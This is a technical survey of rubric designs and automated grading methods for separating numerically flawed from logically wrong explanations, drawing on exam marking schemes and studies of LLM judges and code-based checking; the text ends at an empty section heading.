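To count numerically flawed and wrong explanations separately, a grader needs a rubric that keeps the pattern apart from the numbers. Three designs are common. An *overall scale* gives the whole explanation one score. *Ordered categories* replace the score with named grades, each with its own description. *Separate items* are yes-or-no questions, and the grader records every answer. For the series 7, 10, 13, 16, a grader might record these results for "Start at 7 and add 4":

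| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall scale | 2 out of 3 |
| Ordered categories | numerically flawed |
| Separate items | constant step: yes; starts at 7: yes; step is 3: no |

### One score for different failures

Sacramento's public school district, SCUSD, offers its teachers a *Sample Rubric* that scores mathematics answers from 0 to 3. A 3 requires a correct answer with a complete conceptual explanation. A student can get a 2 with a correct answer and an explanation that mostly lists the procedures. A student with a complete conceptual explanation and a wrong answer, perhaps because of a small miscalculation, also gets a 2.

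In the problem about Judy's dance classes, one student writes, "I did 5 times 5, added 8, then multiplied by 15 twice and got $7,425." Another explains why the income is classes times students times price, but gets $7,245. Both could score 2, although the first needs to explain the reasons for the steps and the second only needs to redo a multiplication. A researcher who sees only the scores, and not the students' work, can't tell the two apart.

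Splitting a score into items helps only if the grader records the score for each item. *Scalable and Explainable Automated Scoring for Open-Ended Constructed Response Math Word Problems* (Hellman, Andrade and Habermehl, 2023), from the education company Pearson, describes rubrics that give one point each for computation, modelling (setting up the right calculation) and reasoning. It points out that a score of 1 out of 3 can mean a bare correct answer or correct reasoning with a wrong computation, so the scoring program it describes reports which points a response earned.

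The wording of a rubric item can also mix pattern and number. In one of their examples, Albert eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each. The rubric has a point for the answer, 48, a point for 2 × 16 and 2 × 8, and a point for 32 + 16. The sample response contains "2*15=32", followed by correct working and the correct total. On a strict reading, the response loses a modelling point, although it multiplies the right quantities and only miscopies the 16. An item such as "multiplies the number of large pizzas by the slices in each" would avoid this.

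Hellman and colleagues' program can also withhold a point when a student gets the right number from the wrong operation, for example by subtracting 2 from 4 instead of dividing 4 by 2.

### Method, accuracy and follow-through marks

British-style exam marking separates method from result more systematically. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), from one of England's exam boards, explains the main kinds of mark:

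- **Method marks (M)** reward a correct method that could lead to the right answer.
- **Accuracy marks (A)** reward a correct result that follows from a correct method.
- **Independent marks (B)** reward a correct fact or value, whatever the method.
- **Dependent marks (dep)** are available only to students who have earned a particular earlier mark.
- **Follow-through marks (ft)** reward correct work that starts from an earlier mistake.

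Judy's problem has two main steps, so a scheme of this kind could have two method marks and one accuracy mark. Suppose a student makes a slip in the first step:

| Step | Correct working | Working with a slip | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the classes | 5 × 5 + 8 = 33 | 5 × 5 + 8 = 32 | method mark earned |
| Find the income | 33 × 15 × 15 = 7,425 | 32 × 15 × 15 = 7,200 | method mark earned, accuracy mark lost |

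The student gets two marks out of three, because the second step is right for a total of 32 classes. A student who forgets Saturday loses the first method mark. If the second method mark depends on the first, that student gets nothing.

Exam mark schemes use "their" for a figure carried forward from a student's own working. In AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for an exam that students usually take at 16, one question has two correct values, −4 and −13. A student earns one of the two marks if the second value equals "their first value − 9". So −5 and −14 earn one mark even though both are wrong, because the student made only one mistake.

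Miscopied numbers get similar treatment. In an example from AQA's guidance, a student correctly works out 12.5 but copies it into the next line as 15.2. The student keeps all three method marks and loses only the accuracy mark, because the slip didn't make the question any easier. (The next line also contains a multiplication error, which the commentary doesn't mention.)

Full method marks and a lost accuracy mark look like the definition of a numerical flaw, but the match is imperfect. Two more of AQA's examples show why:

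- The equation 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7) has the solution −29. One student expands the left side as 16d − 5 instead of 16d − 6, then correctly solves the resulting equation to get −30. The student gets one mark out of three, because the second method mark requires a correct expanded equation and the scheme has no follow-through mark.
- Another student has to solve x³ = 3.375, which gives 1.5, but answers 1.125, apparently after dividing by 3 instead of taking the cube root. This student gets two marks out of three.

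A single wrong number therefore loses more marks than a wrong operation. The marks depend on where the mistake occurs in the working, and only partly on what kind of mistake it is.

Series questions have the same problem. *Nth Term*, a collection of AQA questions from the revision site Physics and Maths Tutor, includes one whose answer is 4n + 2. Students get a method mark for 4n and an accuracy mark for the whole formula. As written, that scheme would give one mark to 4n + 7 and none to 5n + 2, although each has the right pattern and one wrong number. 5n + 2 would get no marks because the method mark requires both the right pattern and the right step.

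AQA also normally gives full marks for a correct answer without working. That is reasonable in an exam but would defeat the purpose of grading an explanation. A rubric for explanations needs pattern items that contain no open numbers and a separate item for each open number. It should give no credit for reasoning that the grader has to infer from the answer.

### Three yes-or-no items for physics explanations

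Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, tested separate items with GPT-4o as the judge. They used explanations that students at the University of Central Florida had written in mechanics exams. One question compared swimmers' speeds at the bottom of two frictionless water slides, another asked for the speed of a ball launched by a spring, and the last asked for the speed of two boulders that collide and stick together. Each question had three yes-or-no items. For the spring question, the explanation had to:

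1. use conservation of mechanical energy
2. include both gravitational and elastic potential energy
3. use the ball's full rise, including the part where the spring is still expanding, to calculate the gravitational energy

The two human graders found that more than 70% of students met each of the first two items, but only about a quarter met the last. With the numbers in the question, the correct speed is about 9.0 metres per second, and leaving out the expansion of the spring gives about 9.7. Someone who saw only the 9.7 could easily mistake it for a numerical flaw, but a grader using the last item would see that part of the calculation is missing.

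Chen and Wan chose not to grade the accuracy of calculations, because the course emphasised choosing and applying the right principles and they considered software such as Python better suited to checking mathematical expressions. Their rubric therefore can't separate fully correct explanations from numerically flawed ones. But the students also entered a final number, so a grader could add a fourth item for whether it was right. A yes on the first three items and a no on the fourth would usually indicate a numerical flaw.

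They preferred yes-or-no items partly because totals can exaggerate agreement. If one grader answers yes, no, yes and another answers yes, yes, no, both give 2 out of 3 but disagree on two items. In their results, graders agree only if all three answers match:

| Question | Responses | Two people agreed | GPT-4o agreed with first person | GPT-4o agreed with second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water slides | 96 | 74.0% | 78.1% | 71.9% |
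| Spring | 83 | 72.3% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Boulders | 77 | 70.1% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

GPT-4o received no reference answer or graded examples. It graded each response five times, and Chen and Wan used the most common set of marks. It agreed with the two human graders about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, because the two disagreed on at least one item in more than a quarter of the responses. For the boulders, a grading assistant and an instructor had originally agreed on only 62.3%, so a second instructor regraded the responses in the assistant's place.

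The table shows the best wording Chen and Wan found for each question. Wording mattered a lot for the spring question, where GPT-4o's marks at first differed from both human graders' marks in 21.7% of responses. It was rejecting answers that left out the final elastic energy, which is zero, and answers that described the extra height in words instead of using the expected expression. After Chen and Wan added notes about these cases, the figure fell to 9.6%.

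More detail didn't always help. For the boulders, GPT-4o differed from both people on 26.0% of responses when the rubric items had no notes. With notes written by an instructor, it differed on 29.9% in a single run. Chen and Wan suspected that the notes made it favour particular expressions over equivalent ones. Notes that addressed its mistakes reduced the disagreement rate to 16.9%. For the water slides, a prompt that required GPT-4o to quote and compare passages in a fixed format nearly doubled the disagreement rate, from 14.6% to 28.1%.

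These improvements may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and Wan measured them on the same responses they had studied to write the notes. The rubric also covered only one method for the boulders, splitting momentum into horizontal and vertical parts. Chen and Wan excluded ten students who had correctly used the law of cosines instead. Models will also sometimes use a correct method that the rubric doesn't cover, so items should describe what the explanation has to establish and, where possible, allow any valid method.

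Differences between the five runs can also help identify responses that GPT-4o may have marked wrongly. Chen and Wan measured how much the runs varied and suggested that a person review any response above a threshold. With five runs, this means reviewing a response unless at least four runs give it identical marks. With the final wordings, a person would have reviewed 39 of the 256 responses, including 14 of the 33 on which GPT-4o differed from both human graders. The rule would have missed the other 19 because GPT-4o gave them the same wrong marks in at least four runs.

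### An exponent and several weights

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, wrote a rubric with separate items for different numbers in one formula. Their models had to work out how a hidden program valued baskets of goods. The program used a standard utility function from economics:

U = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + …)^(1/r)

Here x₁ is the quantity of the first good and a₁ is its weight, and so on for the other goods. The weights add up to 1. The exponent r determines how easily one good can replace another. A model saw pairs of baskets, learned which one had the higher value, and had to state the weights and the exponent. The judge's prompt divided ten points as follows:

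| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| The exponent is right | 2 |
| The weights are right, in order | 6 × the share that are right |
| The weights add up to 1, and there is one for each good | 1 |
| The formula has no unnecessary parts | 1 |

In one example, the true weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the exponent is 0.4. GPT-4o answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with an exponent of 0.5. Every number is wrong, so by this rubric the answer gets 2 out of 10, all for form. If it had given the right weights and an exponent of 1, it would have got 8. But an exponent of 1 turns the formula into a weighted sum, in which the goods are perfect substitutes, so some graders would say the higher-scoring answer has the wrong pattern. The separate results (exponent wrong, four weights out of four right) are far more useful than the total.

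The number of points a model loses for a mistake also depends on the number of goods. The correct weights add up to 1, so a model that gets one wrong must get at least one other wrong too, unless its own weights don't add up to 1. With two goods, it then loses all six points for weights. With six goods, it may lose only two.

For their main results, Geng and colleagues used a different score, 1 minus the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error). If all five numbers count equally, GPT-4o's answer gets about 0.85, much higher than 2 out of 10. The errors are only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but the weights are so small that even a guess is often that close. Neither score measures whether the pattern was right, but that hardly matters here because GPT-4o was working with a known formula and only had to find the numbers.

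For a task in which models had to describe a hidden program, the rubric gave up to five points for correctness and up to five for simplicity, so a short, clear but wrong description could get half marks. The rubric for a second task, describing the rule behind strings of letters, prevented this by giving no points for simplicity if the rule was completely wrong. AQA's dependent marks work the same way, and a rubric for explanations should likewise give no points for numbers if the pattern is completely wrong.

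### What "almost" means on the olympiad scale

Ordered categories can keep different mistakes apart if each category contains only one kind. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* uses four grades for proofs of the kind required at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Grade | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | complete and rigorous |
| Almost | 6 | nearly correct, with minor errors |
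| Partial | 1 | mostly incorrect, with some relevant results |
| Incorrect | 0 | completely incorrect or irrelevant |

The jump from 1 to 6 reflects olympiad grading, where most solutions get either 5 to 7 points because they are essentially correct, or 0 to 2 because they don't solve the problem.

The instructions for the paper's automatic grader allow small gaps in logic under "almost", as well as numerical flaws. In one case, a human grader gave 6 points to a proof whose main lemma (a result that the rest of the proof relies on) lacked a necessary condition, that a line segment must have a fixed slope. The lemma is false without the condition, but adding it makes the proof easy to complete, and no number needs correcting. The grade shows that the proof needs only a small repair, but not whether that repair is to the logic or to a number.

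In the paper's test of models as graders, the "almost" category is even broader because it also includes human scores of 4 and 5. Even the best model chose the same category as the human graders only 54% of the time. Some numerical flaws may also fall outside the "almost" category, since a proof could drop to 1 or 0 if an early miscalculation makes a later step impossible.

The scale suits its purpose, since a proof often contains few numbers and a missing condition matters. To find numerical flaws, a grader could also ask, for every proof that isn't fully correct, whether changing only numbers and calculations would make it fully correct.

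### A complete rubric for the running series

For 7, 10, 13, 16, the reference is "start at 7 and add 3", and both numbers must match exactly. The grader answers these questions in order:

| | Question | Verdict if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the text make any claim about the series? | no explanation |
| 2 | Does it describe how the terms change or how to calculate them? | wrong |
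| 3 | Could that description be true of a series that rises by a constant amount? | wrong |
| 4 | If it gives a step, is the step 3? | numerically flawed |
| 5 | If it gives a first term, is that term 7? | numerically flawed |
| 6 | Are its other numbers and calculations right? | numerically flawed |
| 7 | Could a reader continue the series from it? | incomplete |

The first no determines the verdict, and seven yeses mean that the explanation is fully correct. If the answers to questions 1 to 3 are all yes, the grader should answer questions 4 to 6 even after a no, to record every number that needs correcting. A few conventions settle the details:

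- A formula counts as giving a step and a first term, so the grader works them out before answering. For example, 4n + 3 has a first term of 7 and a step of 4.
- The position n starts at 1 unless the explanation indicates otherwise.
- An explanation may leave out the first term, because the question shows it.
- Question 6 allows follow-through. "Add 4 each time, so the fifth term is 23" contains one mistake, the step, because 23 is correct for a series that starts at 7 and rises by 4.
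- If the explanation offers two conflicting rules without choosing one, the grader assesses both and records the worse verdict. AQA has a similar rule for students who show two methods and give no final answer.

The familiar examples receive the same verdicts as before. "It rises steadily" fails only question 7, "7 and 13 are prime" fails question 2, and "start at 7 and add −3" fails question 3.

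A harder case is "The nth term is 3n + 7, so the numbers go up in threes." It describes a constant rise with a step of 3, so the first four answers are yes. Question 5 is difficult because the formula gives 10 when n is 1 but 7 when n is 0, and programmers often count from 0. The explanation doesn't say where n starts, so the convention of counting from 1 applies, the first term is 10 and the answer is no. Nothing else is wrong, so the verdict is "numerically flawed". Changing the 7 to a 4 or adding "counting from n = 0" would make the explanation fully correct. A more lenient grader could reasonably argue that the model had seen the 7 at the start of the series and must have been counting from 0, but the grader has to adopt that position before reading the explanations and apply it to all of them.

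## Running the explanation as code

A grader who follows a rubric still has to check the calculations. When an explanation describes a calculation, the grader can turn the text into a short program, run it and compare the result with the reference.

### Separating slips from faulty logic

Shrestha and colleagues used this idea to sort wrong answers to word problems into logical and non-logical errors:

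1. Compare the final answer with the reference. If they match, label the response correct and stop.
2. If they differ, have GPT-4o translate the written reasoning into Python, a programming language.
3. Run the program to get a new answer.
4. If the new answer matches the reference, the original mistake was a miscalculation or a miscopied number, so label it a non-logical error. Otherwise, label it a logical error.

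The prompt requires GPT-4o to keep the reasoning unchanged, even if it makes no sense, and to write out every calculation instead of copying its result from the response. GPT-4o also receives a list of the numbers in the problem so it can restore any that the response miscopied.

In one problem, a friend gives Laurel 8,852,986 baby outfits, she gets twice as many at her baby shower, and her mother adds another 5,309,889. The total is 31,868,847. Suppose a response adds the three amounts but makes a slip and gets 31,868,747. The translation would look something like this:

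```python
def solver():
    friend = 8852986
    shower = 2 * friend
    mother = 5309889
    return friend + shower + mother
```

The program returns 31,868,847, so the mistake was only arithmetic. One of the tested models answered 23,015,861 because it left out the friend's outfits. A faithful translation of that response would end with `return shower + mother`, which gives 23,015,861 again, so the error is logical.

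To validate the labels, Shrestha and colleagues classified 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the procedure had labelled 197 correctly (98.5%). They also checked 50 responses with miscopied numbers, and GPT-4o's code had repaired all 50.

### What larger numbers do

For their main experiment, they took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, and replaced the numbers with random ones from six ranges. In the lowest range, each new number had as many digits as the original (one or two), and in the highest, the new numbers were between 1 million and 10 million. They made 50 versions of each question per range, which gave 5,000 problems in each range. Changing the numbers did not change the method needed to solve a question, so in principle logical errors should have been equally common in every range.

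They tested nine models on these problems, and o3-mini on only 100 problems per range. Here are six of the nine, with o3-mini:

| Model | Logical errors, lowest range | Logical errors, highest range | Non-logical errors, lowest range | Non-logical errors, highest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
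| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Logical errors rose by up to 14 percentage points, but for most models non-logical errors rose much more. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 11.8%, while the share of its responses without a logical error fell only from 85.5% to 80.6%.

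With larger numbers, models also seem less likely to use the right method but still able to find it. When Shrestha and colleagues sampled 48 responses per question from four of the weaker models, at least one response had the right logic for 94% or 95% of the questions with numbers in the highest range.

The nine models date from 2024 or earlier. The logic of GPT-4o and o3-mini barely suffered, so I don't expect a large effect on logic in current models.

 

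Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the same question separately with 250 GSM8K problems and six models. Their grader doesn't run code. A language model rewrites each wrong solution with letters in place of numbers, and the grader compares the resulting formula with the correct one. If the formulas match, the mistake was in the calculation. The average error rates were:

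| Numbers in the problem | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 1 to 99 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 44.8% | 19.2% |

Both kinds of error rose again, and calculation errors rose faster. But some of the reasoning errors may be due to unrealistic numbers in the questions. One problem gives the cost "for a washer" at a laundromat. Llama 3.1 70B multiplied the cost by the 23 loads of laundry when it was $50, but treated it as a single payment when it was $5,274, perhaps because that sounds like the price of buying a machine. Across 1,000 versions of this problem in each range, reasoning errors rose from 48 to 855. Yang and colleagues judged from a sample of solutions that unrealistic numbers usually don't affect the reasoning, so this problem may be an extreme case.

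A later study points more towards arithmetic. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 open-weight models on GSM-Symbolic, another set of altered GSM8K problems. They focused on the eight models whose accuracy differed significantly between the original and altered problems. With the usual prompt, larger numbers predicted more wrong answers for four of the eight. When the models answered with Python functions, which a computer then ran, number size no longer had a significant effect on any of them. But the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are much smaller than those in the highest range above, and all the models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the study doesn't settle what happens with very large numbers or newer models.

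### Translators that repair the reasoning

The procedure depends on translating the explanation into code faithfully. If GPT-4o had added the friend's outfits to the second response about Laurel, the program would have returned the right total, and a logical error would have been mistaken for a numerical one. Shrestha and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to make such repairs when it saw the whole problem, so they gave it only the list of numbers.

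Yang and colleagues give the question to the model that rewrites solutions. In a hand check of 50 wrong solutions from each tested model, it correctly rewrote an average of 96% of the calculation errors but only 79% of the reasoning errors. If every failed rewrite of a reasoning error had made it look like a calculation error, the true rate of reasoning errors on problems with the largest numbers would be about 24% instead of 19%. Calculation errors would still be more common, at about 40%, so the main finding would hold.

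Systems that translate proofs into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, have the same weakness. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged that a system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps in students' proofs (2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Although its prompt included an instruction to preserve mistakes, in 12 cases the system corrected a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the Lean statement would not compile otherwise. Translating a word problem into Python creates much less pressure to correct errors, because a program that omits the friend's outfits still runs.

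*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as translators by altering 12,784 correct reasoning steps to make them invalid. If a computer could prove the translation of an altered step, the model had probably corrected the mistake. All four models trained specifically for translation did this often, and those that handled correct steps best were the most prone to it. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it less. Anyone who grades explanations by running them could use the same test by planting known mistakes in correct explanations and counting how many remain after translation.

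### What the labels miss

A response with the right final answer never reaches the translator, so nobody checks its reasoning. In Judy's original problem, each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. An explanation that multiplies the 33 classes by the price twice and ignores the number of students still gets $7,425. Changing the price to $20 exposes the mistake, because the right method then gives $9,900 and the faulty one gives $13,200. Running the translated code with new numbers would therefore catch many faulty methods that happen to give the right answer once.

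How often a correct answer comes with a wrong solution depends on the questions. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025), GPT-4o answered 17 of 50 problems correctly, but three of those answers came with a wrong solution. For o1-preview, two of 32 correct answers did. Some of the problems asked whether something was possible, so a model could be right by saying no for a bad reason. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports rates from 4 of 29 correct answers for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. But those questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, and another model had reached the right answers to them only through flawed reasoning.

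A model can also reach the right answer despite a miscalculation. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model got 26,047 instead of 25,913. The last step took the smaller of −69 and a large positive number based on that result, so the answer was −69 either way.

Checking every step would catch this. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) turns each calculation in a response into an executable expression and compares its result with the stated result. A language model assesses the steps that a computer can't calculate. A model translating the reasoning might leave out a condition because the reasoning violates it. To guard against this, one model first lists the problem's facts and conditions without seeing the reasoning, and a second model then translates the reasoning. The second model also sees the problem, so it could still repair a faulty step while translating it.

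Responses labelled "logical error" can also contain arithmetic mistakes. In another problem from Shrestha and colleagues, Finn sees 9,360,266 tadpoles, then 7,180,820 more come out of hiding and 12,947,038 hide under a rock. One response made the logical error of adding the last number instead of subtracting it, and also got 16,541,186 for the first sum instead of 16,541,086. The error counts therefore understate how often the models miscalculate, as Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge.

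Some responses are counted as logical errors even though they have the right pattern. One question asks for the combined ages of three girls, and a response correctly reduced the total to three times Jessa's age plus 2,301,494. It never substituted Jessa's age, which the question gives, so it had no final number and was counted as a logical error. A grader of explanations should probably accept the formula, or at worst call it incomplete.

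### An earlier version of the idea

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) ran explanations as code. It gave language models more than 2,000 hidden functions to investigate. For a numerical function, a model chose inputs, saw the outputs, and wrote both a description in words and a Python program that approximated the function. Because the model wrote the program itself, no translator could correct errors in it, but nothing guaranteed that the program and the description agreed.

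The grader ran the program on inputs from −128 to 128 and calculated

normalised error = mean of (f(x) − g(x))² / mean of f(x)²

where f is the hidden function and g the model's program. An error below 0.1 counted as success. GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, succeeded on 33% of the numerical functions.

An average over such a wide range can hide a local mistake. One hidden function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 placed the drop between −6 and 0, so at x = 3 its program returns 0.7 instead of about 9.7. But the two functions nearly agree on about 95% of the range, so the normalised error is only about 0.04, well within the limit. To check whether a threshold is right, a grader needs to test many inputs close to it.

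For functions that alter text, the programs had to match the hidden function exactly on ten inputs, and GPT-4 succeeded on 23% of the functions. Its descriptions in words scored 82% on a different test, in which another model used the description to pick the right input-output pair from three options. Schwettmann and colleagues note that this test is more forgiving of vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions, and guessing would score about 33% on it.

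### Refitting the constants

Running an explanation can show that its result is wrong, but it doesn't always show whether the error is in the pattern or in a number. "Start at 7 and add 4" produces 7, 11, 15, 19 however accurately a computer runs it. Under the procedure for word problems, this would count as a logical error, because the 4 isn't a calculation error.

The grader can deal with this by *refitting* the rule, which means finding the values for its open numbers that bring it closest to the data. The usual measure of closeness is the sum of squared differences between the rule's terms and the real ones. For "add 4 each time", the general form is a + d(n − 1), where a is the first term and d is the step. The best values are a = 7 and d = 3, which reproduce 7, 10, 13, 16 exactly, so only the number was wrong.

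"Each term doubles" has the form a·2ⁿ, with only a free to vary. The best value is

a = (7×2 + 10×4 + 13×8 + 16×16) / (2² + 4² + 8² + 16²) = 414/340 ≈ 1.22

which gives about 2.4, 4.9, 9.7 and 19.5. No starting value rescues the rule, so the pattern is wrong.

More flexible forms are harder to reject. The table adds two of them and shows what each fitted rule predicts for the fifth term, which is really 19:

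| Form | Free constants | Best fit to the first four terms | Fifth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step, a + d(n − 1) | 2 | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 19 |
| Doubling, a·2ⁿ | 1 | 2.4, 4.9, 9.7, 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Constant multiplier, a·rⁿ | 2 | 7.5, 9.7, 12.6, 16.3 | 21.1 |
| Repeating cycle of four numbers | 4 | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 7 |

With a free multiplier, the rule comes within about half a unit of every term used to fit it, and a grader with a generous tolerance might accept it. But for the tenth term, the rule gives about 77 instead of 34. The repeating cycle fits perfectly, but it would fit any four numbers, so this is no evidence for the pattern. The grader should hold some terms back, fit the constants to the rest, and accept the pattern only if the fitted rule also predicts the held-out terms.

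Even with held-out terms, the grader has to mark the open numbers in advance. For example, the response that left out the friend's outfits calculated 2 × friend + mother, but the right total is 3 × friend + mother. If the 2 were open, refitting would change it to 3, and the new rule would be right for every version of the problem, including the held-out ones. The grader would then mistake the missing step for a wrong number. But the 2 comes from the word "twice" in the question, so it should stay fixed, and the explanation is wrong.

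## How reliably graders recognise a numerical flaw

Running an explanation as code works only if the text describes a calculation and a model translates it faithfully. Many graders instead use a judge that reads the text. To grade a numerical flaw correctly, the judge has to notice the wrong number and then label the explanation numerically flawed rather than fully correct or wrong.

### Planting errors in good answers

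In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges notice errors planted in good answers. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote the answers so that each new version contained one kind of error. Graduate students checked the rewrites. In one test, a judge scored the original and altered answers separately, and the error counted as noticed if the altered answer scored lower. In another, the judge had the original answer as a reference, and the error counted as noticed if the altered answer got less than full marks.

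The judges are several generations old, so the rates are now history, but the design is still useful. The table gives the share of altered answers that GPT-4-Turbo marked down, calculated from the published counts:

| Planted change | Kind of answer | No reference | No reference, with rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number (1987 becomes 1887) | factual | 41% | 23% | 92% |
| Wrong calculation (2 + 3 = 6) | reasoning | 75% | 68% | 96% |
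| Number miscopied from the question | reasoning | 83% | 77% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | reasoning | 78% | 73% | 87% |
| Right working, wrong final answer | reasoning | 55% | 51% | 99% |
| Wrong formula (2πr for πr²) | reasoning | 75% | 69% | 99% |
| Harmless rewording | all kinds | 29% | 4% | 37% |

The wrong numbers in the first row were in factual answers, where a judge without a reference can notice a wrong date only if it knows the right one. GPT-4-Turbo did little better on other errors in factual answers, noticing 36% of missing facts and 53% of facts turned into their opposites. In reasoning problems, where it could redo a sum or look back at the question, it noticed wrong calculations and wrong formulas equally often. So the study is no evidence that a wrong number is harder to notice than a wrong pattern in the same kind of text.

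For grading explanations, it matters more whether the judge can see something that contradicts the number. The series 7, 10, 13, 16 contradicts "start at 7 and add 4", so a judge can catch the mistake without a reference. But nothing in "the model refuses applicants with incomes below 35,000" reveals that the real threshold is 30,000, so a judge without the reference is in much the same position as GPT-4-Turbo was with the dates. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did even worse, noticing 15% and 11% of the wrong numbers in factual answers.

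The other rows of the table should be read alongside the last, which shows how often graders marked down harmless rewordings. Without a reference or rubric, GPT-4-Turbo marked down 41% of the answers with wrong numbers but also 29% of the harmless rewordings, so a lower score was weak evidence that a number was wrong. This comparison is rough because the rewordings covered all kinds of answers. With the reference, Llama 3 70B marked down nearly every answer with a wrong number, but also 87% of the harmless rewordings.

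The rubric made GPT-4-Turbo more lenient towards both errors and rewordings. This may be partly because the scale ran only from 1 to 3, which left little room for a small deduction. When Doddapaneni and colleagues extended it to 5 points, the judge detected slightly more errors.

### Noticing an error without grading it properly

A judge can mention a mistake in its comments and still give the wrong grade. When GPT-4-Turbo graded reasoning problems without a reference, its score didn't fall for 124 of the 494 altered answers. Its comments mentioned a mistake in 47 of those 124 cases, according to another model that read them. For factual answers with wrong numbers, the comments mentioned a mistake in only 3 of the 44 cases where the score didn't fall.

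The size of the deduction doesn't identify the kind of error. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers out of 10 with the reference, it gave less than 8 to 88% of those with a wrong calculation and 84% of those with a wrong formula. Among factual answers, it gave less than 8 to only 43% of those with a wrong number, but to 84% of those with a fact turned into its opposite.

To find out whether judges can separate the two kinds of error, a test has to offer them a verdict between right and wrong.

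### Judges and the middle grade

The closest large test uses olympiad proofs, which experts graded as correct, almost, partial or incorrect, though "almost" is only a rough stand-in for "numerically flawed" because it also covers small gaps in logic. In IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a judge sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. The results for five models were:

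| Judge | Same grade as the experts | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% |

The mean absolute error is the average difference between the judge's points and the experts', given here as a percentage of the seven points available, so an error of 20.2% is about 1.4 points. Even a perfect judge would have an error of 3.9%, because the experts used every mark from 0 to 7, while the judge's four grades convert only to 7, 6, 1 and 0.

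The two measures rank different judges first. Gemini Deep Think chose the right grade less often than o3, but its mistakes were smaller on average. The mean error is a poor measure of how well a judge finds numerical flaws, because grading an "almost" proof as correct adds only one point of error, while grading it as partial adds five. A judge could therefore grade every slightly flawed proof as correct and still have a low mean error.

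Averaging scores over many problems hides such mistakes even more. The same paper describes a judge called ProofAutoGrader, which also receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. When it graded 14 models on two sets of 30 problems, the correlation between its average scores and the human ones was 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set. Mistakes on single proofs partly cancel out over 30 problems, so a judge can rank models well and still be unreliable about any one proof.

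Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, published how ProofAutoGrader graded the "almost" proofs in IMO-GradingBench. They also built a program that repeatedly edits its own code, tests each new version and builds on the more successful ones. After 200 rounds, starting from ProofAutoGrader, it produced an improved judge. The published gains imply that the set contained 162 "almost" proofs, which gives these rows:

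| Judge | Graded correct | Graded almost | Graded partial | Graded incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader | 98 | 13 | 24 | 27 |
| Improved judge | 70 | 43 | 31 | 18 |

ProofAutoGrader recognised 8% of the "almost" proofs as such and passed 60% as correct. The improved judge recognised 27% but still passed a larger share as correct.

The overall figures barely show this change. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, and mean error fell only from 17.8% to 17.5%, so the two judges look practically the same on that measure.

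The middle grade may have become more common because the new grading instructions cap any proof with a computational error, however minor, at 6 points, and tell the judge to give 6 instead of 7 when in doubt. This strictness also made the judge recognise fewer of the 300 fully correct proofs, 257 instead of 275. The instructions describe a score of 6 as rare, at around 5% of proofs, although about 16% of the proofs in the set were "almost". This description may have kept the judge from using the grade more often. A rubric for explanations should probably not tell the judge how common each verdict is, unless someone has measured it.

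The gain may be slightly overstated, because the program had used some of the same proofs while improving the judge. On proofs it hadn't used, accuracy rose from 67% to 70%.

### Planted flaws in olympiad proofs

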